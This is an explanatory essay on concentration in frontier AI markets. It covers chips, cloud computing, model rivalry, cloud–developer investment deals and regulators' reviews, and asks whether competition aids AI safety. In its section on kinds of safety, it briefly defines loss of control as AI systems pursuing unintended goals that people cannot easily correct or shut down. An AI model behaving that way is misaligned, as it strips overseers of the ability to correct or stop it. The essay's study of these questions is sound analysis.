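# Concentration in frontier AI and the case for competition as a safety measure

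## The AI supply chain and the question at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such models write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Only a few developers, the firms that train AI models, can build them. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, specialize in AI, while others belong to larger groups, such as Google. All depend on a few companies for chips, computing power and money. Competition authorities watch this market because they are concerned about prices, choice and innovation. Competition may also affect safety, and people who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about whether more rivals would make the leading developers more careful or more hurried.

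### From chips to applications

*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a paper by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI industry into five stages: hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications.

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, many of them at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first made for video games, suit this work, and Nvidia still dominates their design, ahead of AMD, Intel and several Chinese firms. Part of its dominance comes from CUDA, a programming platform that it bundles with its chips. CUDA has become the industry standard, so a customer who changes chips has to change tools as well. Nvidia leaves manufacturing to others. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their circuits,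 and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

Few developers own all the data centres they need, so most rent computing power from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They need this computing power to train models and then to run them for customers for as long as the models are on sale. Leaving a cloud provider can be expensive, since some charge fees for moving data out and tie customers to their own software.

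Training data include text, images, audio and video. Much of this material came from the public internet, but private data are becoming more valuable as good public data become scarcer. Google, Meta and Microsoft collect a great deal of private data through services such as Gmail, Facebook and LinkedIn. Specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mercor find and label data for developers.

The best-known developers at the model stage are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others include xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Most of the leading American developers keep their best models on their own or rented computers and charge for access. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it. The last stage is applications, which are what most people see. They include chatbots such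 as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and many narrower products.

Vertical integration means that one firm operates at several stages of supply, and *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) found a lot of it among the 20 largest AI firms. Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are present at most or all of the five stages, as are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China, though some of that activity serves only the firm itself. Using the annual filings of the listed American giants, the study estimates that they operated at about two stages on average in the early 2000s and now operate at three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, lead in models but sell little computing power to outsiders, and they are building up their own capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

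A developer can therefore buy from a competitor. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents. They found, for example, that OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, although Google sells rival models. They describe the industry as a network rather than a line, partly because a firm can supply one organisation and buy from another. Their map is most detailed around the 36 model providers where the search began, and it misses private deals. It is good evidence that such ties exist but weaker evidence of how much each one matters. Where a supplier is also a rival, competition authorities look for foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers.

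### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of an input such as computing power. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

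Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The leader in this example has 40 percent of the market but contributes more than half of the index. A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, which is the maximum, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the four firms in this example.

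American agencies use the index to screen mergers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), they treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, their combined share of 30 percent would contribute 900 points instead of 500, and the index would rise to 3,400. That 400-point increase is four times the 100-point threshold. The Global Legal Post reports that the agencies have kept these guidelines under the second Trump administration.

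The result depends heavily on how one defines the market. Suppose that the two smaller firms sell only older, weaker models. A customer who needs the most capable model then has two suppliers, with about 57 and 43 percent of that narrower market, and the index there is about 5,100, even though no firm's sales have changed. The stage of supply matters just as much. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an index for every stage and gets 10,000 for the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only ASML supplies, and 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, compared with about 1,150 for the use of frontier models.

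A high score also does not prove that a firm is abusing a strong position. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that a firm may have a large share because it is better or cheaper than its rivals, so one has to ask why concentration rose in each market.

### How a few firms can still face pressure

Firms in a concentrated market can still face competitive pressure if others could easily enter. William Baumol built a theory on this idea. In its strict version, set out in *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982), a market is perfectly contestable if entrants have no disadvantage in technique or perceived quality against existing firms and can recover all their entry costs if they leave.

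Suppose a single firm charges $12 for a product that costs $10 to supply, including a normal return on capital. An outsider can set up at the same cost, charge $11, take the customers, then sell its equipment and leave when the first firm cuts its price. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. The first firm can prevent it only by charging about $10 from the start. The threat of entry is therefore enough to keep even a monopolist in such a market from earning excess profit.

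Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and thought real markets rarely if ever reach it. The usual obstacle is sunk cost, money a firm cannot recover when it leaves the market. Baumol and Lee (1991), in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, cite studies that found ocean freight highly contestable, or potentially so, and air travel less contestable than people had believed when the United States deregulated it. They also report that economists disagree about small barriers to entry. Some argue that even a small barrier removes most of the competitive pressure on existing firms, while others have evidence that small barriers reduce it only slightly.

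Frontier AI is far from the ideal. A developer that leaves the market can sell its chips or end its cloud contract, but it cannot recover what it spent training a model that nobody wants. In *Neural Network Effects*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking based on market data from October 2024, the economist Anton Korinek put the initial training cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and rising, with low running costs afterwards. This favours firms that can spread the training cost over many customers.

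In a looser and more useful sense, a market is contestable if a new or smaller firm could realistically take customers from the leaders. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from an organisation of mostly rich countries, identifies the critical issue as whether AI markets will stay contestable. It finds that prices have fallen and the lead in models has changed hands repeatedly, but that control of chips, cloud computing and data could still give a handful of firms a lasting advantage. Much depends on market access, the ability of new firms to obtain inputs and reach customers on workable terms.

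### Safety, and who bears the harm

Contestability makes a firm behave well because its customers could go elsewhere, but only on the things those customers care about. Whether it makes AI safer therefore depends on what "safety" means, and participants in the debate use the word for four different aims.

The most familiar aim of AI safety is to reduce everyday errors, such as inventing a court case or miscalculating the dose of a drug. In misuse, the model works as designed, but a person uses it for fraud, computer break-ins or making a weapon. Loss of control refers to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and that people cannot easily correct or shut down. In an abuse of power, the system works as intended for the company or government that controls it, which uses it, for example, to spy on opponents or to put itself beyond the reach of courts and elections.

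Customers notice everyday errors because they suffer them. A law firm that receives invented citations, for example, can switch to another developer. Much of the other harm is external, meaning that it falls on people other than the developer and its customers, so neither has full reason to prevent it.

Suppose a criminal pays for access to a model and uses it to write malicious software, which shuts down a hospital's computers for a week at a cost of $5 million. A stricter filter would have stopped him, but it would have cost the developer $1 million in engineering and lost sales, because filters also block some harmless requests. The developer loses only $200,000 from the attack, in legal fees and reputation, so it saves $800,000 by going without the filter. The hospital cannot punish the developer by switching to a competitor, because it was never a customer. A law that made the developer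 pay for the damage would make the filter the less expensive choice.

Korinek describes AI as "rife with externalities", the economists' term for effects of this kind, and concludes that the market alone will not steer the technology well. He also warns that an overly concentrated market for models could create unprecedented accumulations of economic and political power, but accepts that safety may require some central control. These two positions are consistent if the first is about abuse of power and the second is about misuse or loss of control, but then evidence on one kind of safety cannot settle the argument about another.

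### Three kinds of entrant

"New entrants", a phrase as loose as "safety", can mean firms that train frontier models, firms that build on existing models, or independent evaluators that test other firms' models. These groups face different barriers. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper in favour of combining many specialised models, distinguishes the resources a firm needs to compete with a general-purpose model from the market access that a good specialist lacks.

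A new company that trains frontier models, as xAI did to compete with the leaders, gives customers another choice. It also adds another team advancing AI capabilities and another powerful model to keep safe.

A firm that builds on an existing model usually adds no new frontier capability, but it can carry the original's faults into new uses, or catch them if it knows its own field well. IBM, for instance, is embedding OpenAI's models in the platform it uses to deliver consulting services, according to the dataset of Cen and colleagues. They argue that maps like theirs can show where risk begins and which firms inherit it.

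Independent evaluators can expose dangers without adding a rival model, but their value depends on whether developers give them enough access and let them report what they find.

Those who favour opening the market claim that rivals and new entrants would make AI safer by holding developers accountable for what they build. Their opponents claim that more competition would make developers rush, and that safety requires the resources of large developers.

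## How concentrated frontier AI is and whether leads last

The case for opening the market is weaker if frontier developers already compete strongly than if one or two of them are pulling away from the rest. Nvidia dominates chips and three firms hold most of the cloud market, but the lead in models has changed hands repeatedly. Several economic forces could still end the rivalry among model developers.

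### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia held 90 percent of the GPU market in 2023, a figure the OECD takes from Gambacorta and Shreeti. Newer estimates are less well supported. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) cites a share of 80 to 90 percent for AI training chips, but its source is a market commentary on a trading platform's website rather than a count of chips sold.

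GPU shares also leave out TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. According to *Who owns the world's compute?*, a note from the research organisation Epoch AI, Google holds about 25 percent of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and TPUs provide about three quarters of that. The TPUs Google holds therefore make up roughly 19 percent of the total, which leaves at most 81 percent for Nvidia and other chipmakers. Nvidia also faces some competition for outside customers. Anthropic rents large numbers of TPUs and of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Google now sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, as TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reported.

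Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned 61 percent of worldwide revenue from cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent a year after that, according to estimates in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Later estimates from the same market research firm, reported in Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) and in TelecomTV's article, suggest that the rise has stopped.

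| Share of cloud infrastructure revenue | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| All three (rounded separately) | 63% | 63% | 61% |

The OECD puts the three firms' share at 74 percent in 2023, while Synergy puts it at 61 percent for the same year. The two sources probably define the market differently, so the higher OECD figure is probably not a sign that the firms have lost a lot of ground since then.

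Synergy's latest market-share figures imply an HHI of between 1,300 and 1,400, a level American agencies would call moderately concentrated. The three leaders contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293 points. No other provider has more than about 4 percent, so the others together add fewer than 100. A year earlier the leaders alone contributed 1,410 points. Some of the share they lost went to newcomers. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, launched cloud services in 2026 and already has about 3 percent. Anthropic and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, each have 2 percent, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

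Only about a third of this market is specific to AI. Synergy reports that specialist AI clouds have a much larger share of the AI segments than of the market as a whole, so the big three may be somewhat weaker in those segments than the table suggests. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told TelecomTV that many of the newcomers would find it hard to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

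### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

Cloud revenue leaves out the chips that Google and Meta use for their own models and products, so Epoch AI counts the chips themselves. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch AI uses the top speed in each chip's specifications to convert them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A Google chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s, though real performance depends on the work.

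Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of total AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Each of the largest American owners had more than that. Yet the OECD counts Chinese developers among those offering the best models for their price. A developer can evidently compete without having the most computing power, though it still needs a great deal.

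Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud provider, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, barely appear among the owners. The best source on use is Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though its estimates for the end of 2025 are more tentative. It estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the computing power of the world's working AI chips, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The total was probably under half even including xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta.

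The rest goes to smaller developers, to open-weight models, and to other uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. An entrant could in principle bid for some of this capacity, but it would face stiff competition because OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two firms together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total each year, they will have about 80 percent within five years. They could not keep outgrowing the industry after that, because they would already have most of the capacity. An entrant would also have to pay higher prices. Epoch AI notes that an hour of GPU time rose in price by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and thinks these two developers are the most likely cause.

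### Who uses the models

The OECD says that data on market shares for models are hard to get, and the published figures are patchy. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reproduce an estimate of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. OpenAI had 39 percent and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had 30 percent. Google had 7 percent, and Anthropic was too small to list separately.

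Business use has changed a great deal since. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at its current rate, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Synergy estimates that Anthropic had about 2 percent of cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about 1 percent. These shares cover only platform services, so they should exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, and rounding matters a lot with such small numbers. Still, they suggest that OpenAI, whose models accounted for 69 percent of spending in 2023, no longer has a secure lead among business customers.

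The evidence on consumer use is older. Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024 that OpenAI had a significant lead in user numbers, which they attributed to being first. A developer can evidently keep its users for some time after others have matched its technology.

### Why the market could concentrate

Korinek and Vipra start from the high training costs and low running costs described earlier, then add a smaller fixed cost of adapting a model to each area of use. A fixed training cost strongly favours the developer with more users.

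Suppose that training a competitive model costs $1 billion a year, serving one user costs $20 a year, and every developer charges each user $40 a year. Each user then contributes $20 towards training. A developer with 100 million users has $2 billion left after serving costs and makes a profit of $1 billion. A developer with 10 million users has only $200 million left and loses $800 million, although its model and price are the same. The training cost comes to $10 per user for the first developer and $100 for the second.

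A developer in this example needs 50 million users to break even, so a market of 200 million users can support four developers. If the training cost triples to $3 billion, the break-even point rises to 150 million users, and the same market can support only one developer. If the market also triples, to 600 million users, it can again support four. Training costs could plausibly triple. Korinek and Vipra cite research showing that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years, but they consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

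Economies of scope add to the advantage of size. A developer can spread the cost of training one model over many markets by using it to correct prose, plan holidays, check code and give health advice. A rival that sells only to lawyers has to recover the cost of an equally capable model from lawyers alone, unless it builds on somebody else's model.

Data can favour large developers in two ways. First, users generate material that helps improve the model, which then attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra take this feedback loop seriously but do not consider user data the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can catch up if each additional batch of data is worth much less than the last. Second, leading developers can afford expensive content licences far more easily than small ones can. Küsters and Kullas report that OpenAI's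 deal with the publisher News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's technology. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training other systems, reduce the need for such licences but do not eliminate it.

Scarce talent also favors the leaders. Researchers want to work where they have the most computing power and the best colleagues, so a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Training more researchers takes years, and the universities that train them are losing staff to the same companies.

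Korinek and Vipra compare the frontier AI market with those of the early internet platforms. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be the one that survived. Most eventually gave up, leaving one or a few with very large profits. But AI lacks one of the strongest reasons for everyone to end up with the same supplier, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else signs up, whereas a social network becomes more useful as one's friends join it.

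### Signs of rivalry

Early predictions of concentration have not held up well. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, written for an April 2024 meeting, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a two-tier market. Models from OpenAI and Google scored about 90 on a test of general knowledge and problem solving, while no other developer's model scored above 82, with Anthropic sixth. Korinek and Vipra expected the cost of computing power to keep the top tier small.

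By November of that year, they counted 16 developers whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4. Anthropic had briefly held first place in a widely used ranking in March, and Google had taken it from OpenAI in August. OpenAI had repeatedly released an update soon after losing first place. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three. Küsters and Kullas also report that competition among models has been stronger than they expected in 2024.

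That ranking came from LMSYS, a project that asks users to choose the better of two models' answers to the same request. It turns the votes into scores with a formula borrowed from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and Google's had 1,303, so users would prefer OpenAI's answer about 55 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, had 1,267 points, which gives OpenAI's model about a 60 percent chance of beating it. That gap was modest for a model anyone could download, although votes on ordinary requests may not measure performance on the hardest tasks well. In May 2026 Epoch AI still judged open-weight models such as DeepSeek's to be not too far behind in quality.

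According to the OECD, the number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models rose from 22 to 453. Over roughly the past three years, the number of developers on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier grew from two to eight. Models typically stay on that frontier for only a few months.

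The OECD's frontier consists of the models that offer the highest quality for their price, which are not always the most capable models. Imagine three models with quality scores of 60, 50 and 45, which cost $5, $1 and $2 for the same amount of text. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not, because the second is both better and cheaper. The second is on it because of its low price, and its developer might be unable to build a model that scores 60. The eight developers on this frontier therefore may not all be able to build the most capable models. Most of the 47 developers also have far less computing power than the five that Epoch AI examined. The leading developer has changed often, but mostly within a small group.

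Falling prices are the strongest sign of competition. The OECD finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, so work that cost $100 at the start cost a little over $20 at the end. Customers' bills may not have shrunk, though, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, process far more text than chatbots do. If an agent needs ten times as much text to do a $20 job, the job costs $200.

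Low prices are also weak evidence of how many developers can survive. Korinek and Vipra thought that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models, which is close to what economists call Bertrand competition. In its simplest form, firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. In the numerical example above, that price is $20, and at that price no developer recovers any of its training cost, however many users it has. Developers can then continue only while investors or other parts of the business cover their losses. Early internet platforms operated this way before most of them disappeared.

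The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents communications and technology firms, takes a more favourable view. Its report *Generative AI* (2026), prepared by the consultancy RBB Economics, points to falling prices, leaders that keep losing their lead, and startups that capture most of the new revenue from applications. RBB concludes that the evidence up to October 2026 is consistent with effective competition, and prefers vigilance to broad regulation in advance. That conclusion suits CCIA, whose members could face such regulation, but the OECD reports much the same facts about prices and leadership. RBB and the OECD differ mainly over how much weight to give to control of chips, cloud computing and data. The success of startups in applications does not settle that question, because many of them depend on larger firms' models and computing power.

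### Whether the rivalry can last

The first threat comes from personal agents that buy things, send emails and make reservations for their users. Max von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, he accepts that people can switch between language models fairly easily, but argues that agents will be much harder to leave. A competitor's agent would have to gain access to the user's bank, calendar and email accounts and learn her preferences from the beginning. Küsters and Kullas add that users cannot transfer the data from their past conversations to another developer.

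Established technology firms have a head start in AI agents because, as von Thun points out, they can build them into products that people already use. Google does this with its search engine and phone software, Meta with its messaging and social media apps, and Microsoft with its office programs. If customers choose an agent because it came with their phone or office software, a specialist such as Anthropic could lose them even if its model is better. The OECD also warns that worries about computer security could push customers towards large firms that sell agents and protection together. Von Thun acknowledges that the market for agents is still competitive. His argument is a forecast, and he supports it with examples of bundling but gives no figures on how many users have become locked in.

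A fall in AI investment could also reduce the number of developers. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the U.S. Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the numerical example, the developer with 10 million users loses $800 million a year and depends on investors to cover the loss. If they stop, it has to find a buyer, and the most likely buyers are large groups with profits from other businesses.

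Smaller versions of this have already happened without a bust. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra link all three deals to the rising cost of frontier models. But a bust would also hurt the buyers. Epoch AI estimates that spending on data centres and chips already takes up most of the operating profits of the large groups building them. A bust would probably also make computing power cheaper, which would help any entrant that still had money. Wheeler's warning is most plausible if a bust cuts off outside investment but leaves the large groups' older businesses intact.

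The most lasting lead could come from AI that speeds up its developer's own research, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer whose staff have better models can build the next model faster, and that model speeds up work on the one after it. If a leader starts three months ahead and uses its models to cut the time per generation from 12 months to 10, while its rival still takes 12, its lead grows by two months with each generation and reaches 13 months after five. The lead would grow even faster if each new model sped up research further.

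The loop has limits. If each advance is harder to make than the last, better tools may only keep progress from slowing. The leader also loses part of its advantage when it sells its best model, because rivals can use that model in their own research. The early evidence is mixed. Google said in 2024 that AI was writing more than a quarter of its new code, yet the OECD still found frequent changes on its price-quality frontier in April 2026.

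Whether a lead lasts therefore depends largely on how long developers keep their best models to themselves. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large established firms, and Korinek and Vipra suggest that outsiders should get swift access to the leaders' best tools. Without that access, a small lead could become permanent. In the extreme case, a model that can improve itself without human help would put its developer ever further ahead, and even an entrant with ample money and chips might be unable to catch up.

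## How cloud providers and strategic investors shape the market

Specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise much of their money from the companies that sell them computing power. In a strategic investment, a supplier or customer takes a stake in a firm and also seeks a commercial tie, such as the firm's commitment to buy the investor's cloud services. These investments have allowed two young companies to compete with Google and Meta. They have also given Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all develop their own models, a share in their competitors' success and a close view of those competitors' plans.

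### How a deal works

A cloud provider gives an AI developer cash, or credits that the developer can spend only on the provider's services, in return for shares or a right to part of the profits. The developer also contracts to buy a set amount of computing power over several years. It pays the provider as it trains models and runs them for customers, and the provider counts these payments as revenue. Many deals give the provider other benefits, such as a share of the developer's revenue, the right to sell the developer's models to cloud customers, early access to new models, or information about the developer's technology and finances.

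Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $4 billion on the provider's cloud over five years. If the computing power costs $2.4 billion to supply, the provider spends a net $2.4 billion on a stake that would have cost an ordinary investor $4 billion. It gets this discount only if it had spare capacity. If it turned away other customers who would have paid the same $4 billion, the stake effectively cost it the full price.

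The U.S. Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) calls this circular spending. It collects the publicly reported terms of three partnerships as of January 2025.

| Partnership | Invested | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, without any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
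| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. At least one provider has publicly claimed that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggested to the staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One also noted that it would recover the cost of its equipment even if the developer failed, because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. That reasoning is weaker in a general bust, when other customers would be cutting back too.

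### Microsoft and OpenAI in numbers

The deal between Microsoft and OpenAI has the most published figures. Microsoft had committed $13 billion by September 2025 and paid $11.6 billion of it, according to a company filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. OpenAI restructured the following month, and Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27 percent at about $135 billion, more than ten times what it had committed. That implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion (135 / 0.27). As part of the same agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

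Microsoft earned $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the next quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The $10 billion was almost 11 percent of Microsoft's total sales that quarter. Revenue over the 15 months was more than two and a half times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest in OpenAI, so most of it must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors, though the published figures do not separate the two. The revenue is not all profit, because Microsoft has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September.

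Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI combines payments for computing power with a share of OpenAI's own revenue, and Microsoft has not disclosed the split. The share is reportedly 20 percent, although neither company has confirmed the number. At that rate, when a customer pays OpenAI $100, Microsoft gets $20, plus part of the remaining $80 as payment for computing if the model runs on Azure. Even if the whole $10 billion had been for cloud services, OpenAI would need more than six years at the same pace to spend $250 billion.

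Microsoft depends on OpenAI as well. At the end of 2025, its business customers had contracted for $625 billion of future purchases, of which about 45 percent, or $280 billion, was linked to OpenAI, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose its most important cloud customer and much of the value of its stake.

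Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has become much less restrictive. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In January 2025, Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2025). That October, it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Under terms Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally have to appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

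In a leaked memo, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that its exclusive partnership with Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*. By then Amazon had agreed to a $50 billion deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft had reportedly considered legal action over it. This suggests that a developer can negotiate an end to exclusivity when another large supplier wants its business, though a developer with weaker models would have less bargaining power.

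### Amazon, Google and Nvidia

OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon follows the usual pattern on a larger scale. According to the companies' announcement, Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing cloud contract with Amazon.

Amazon, which has an older relationship with Anthropic, became its main provider for cloud services and training, and Anthropic helps design Amazon's Trainium chips. The FTC staff found that one provider valued its partnership partly because it kept a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Such deals can therefore weaken Nvidia's hold on the chip market while strengthening the cloud providers. Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them.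 Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

According to Storyboard18, Microsoft also invested $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power on Azure, six times as much.

Nvidia can gain from investing in an AI developer even without a contract to sell anything to it directly. Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it committed $30 billion to OpenAI in the February 2026 funding round that included Amazon. When these developers rent computing power, the cloud provider buys many of the chips from Nvidia.

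By late 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had each invested, or agreed to invest, in both OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes each developer less dependent on any one investor. It could also weaken competition, because an investor that owns part of two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other. A new developer is in a more awkward position, since nearly every large supplier it approaches has invested in its competitors.

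### What the FTC staff found

Press releases about these deals leave out many of the terms, so in January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide contracts and internal documents. It received material until September, and its staff published the results in January 2025. The staff removed confidential details, so the report often describes what a provider did without naming it.

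The partnerships differed in how much influence they gave the investor. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. At least one partnership gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions. In at least one, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

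Providers also learned a great deal about companies that competed with them. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer updates. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Engineers from one partner could work inside the other, and one company called this "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Even a provider with no use for the models learned what kind of data centres and chips a leading developer would soon need.

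How the providers used this knowledge affects how many independent models exist. At least one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until it could build a competitive model itself, so its investment in one developer helped create another. But executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. That deal may have kept a possible competitor out of the market.

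The staff's evidence on smaller developers is suggestive but thin. The partners received much larger discounts on computing power than some of those advertised to the public, but the staff could not compare them with other privately negotiated prices. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods and were unable to sign long contracts. GPUs were scarce everywhere that year, so startups might have struggled to get them even without the partnerships.

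The staff were concerned that the deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled people, make it harder for the partners to change provider, and give providers sensitive information that others lack. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law or that competition had suffered.

Two of the five commissioners thought even this went too far. Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publication in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* but called the discussion of future effects speculation and advised readers to skip it. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He still wanted the agency to keep large technology firms from controlling AI innovators in order to blunt a threat to themselves.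 The commissioners disagreed about the strength of the evidence. The documents show what providers could learn and demand in 2024, but not whether rivals paid more or left the market as a result.

### Why the UK did not treat the partnerships as mergers

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger only if two businesses stop being distinct. This can happen well before one company buys a majority of the other, because British law requires only "material influence" over its policy. Under the rules in force in 2024, the target also had to have more than £70 million in UK turnover, or the deal had to give the two companies at least a quarter of the supply of some product or increase a share that was already that high.

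The CMA closed its case on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the companies did not have the required share of supply. Two months later, it cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic because it found that Google had not gained material influence over the company.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took until March 2025 to decide that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no new change to review. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff as a merger, although Microsoft never bought the company. It cleared that deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

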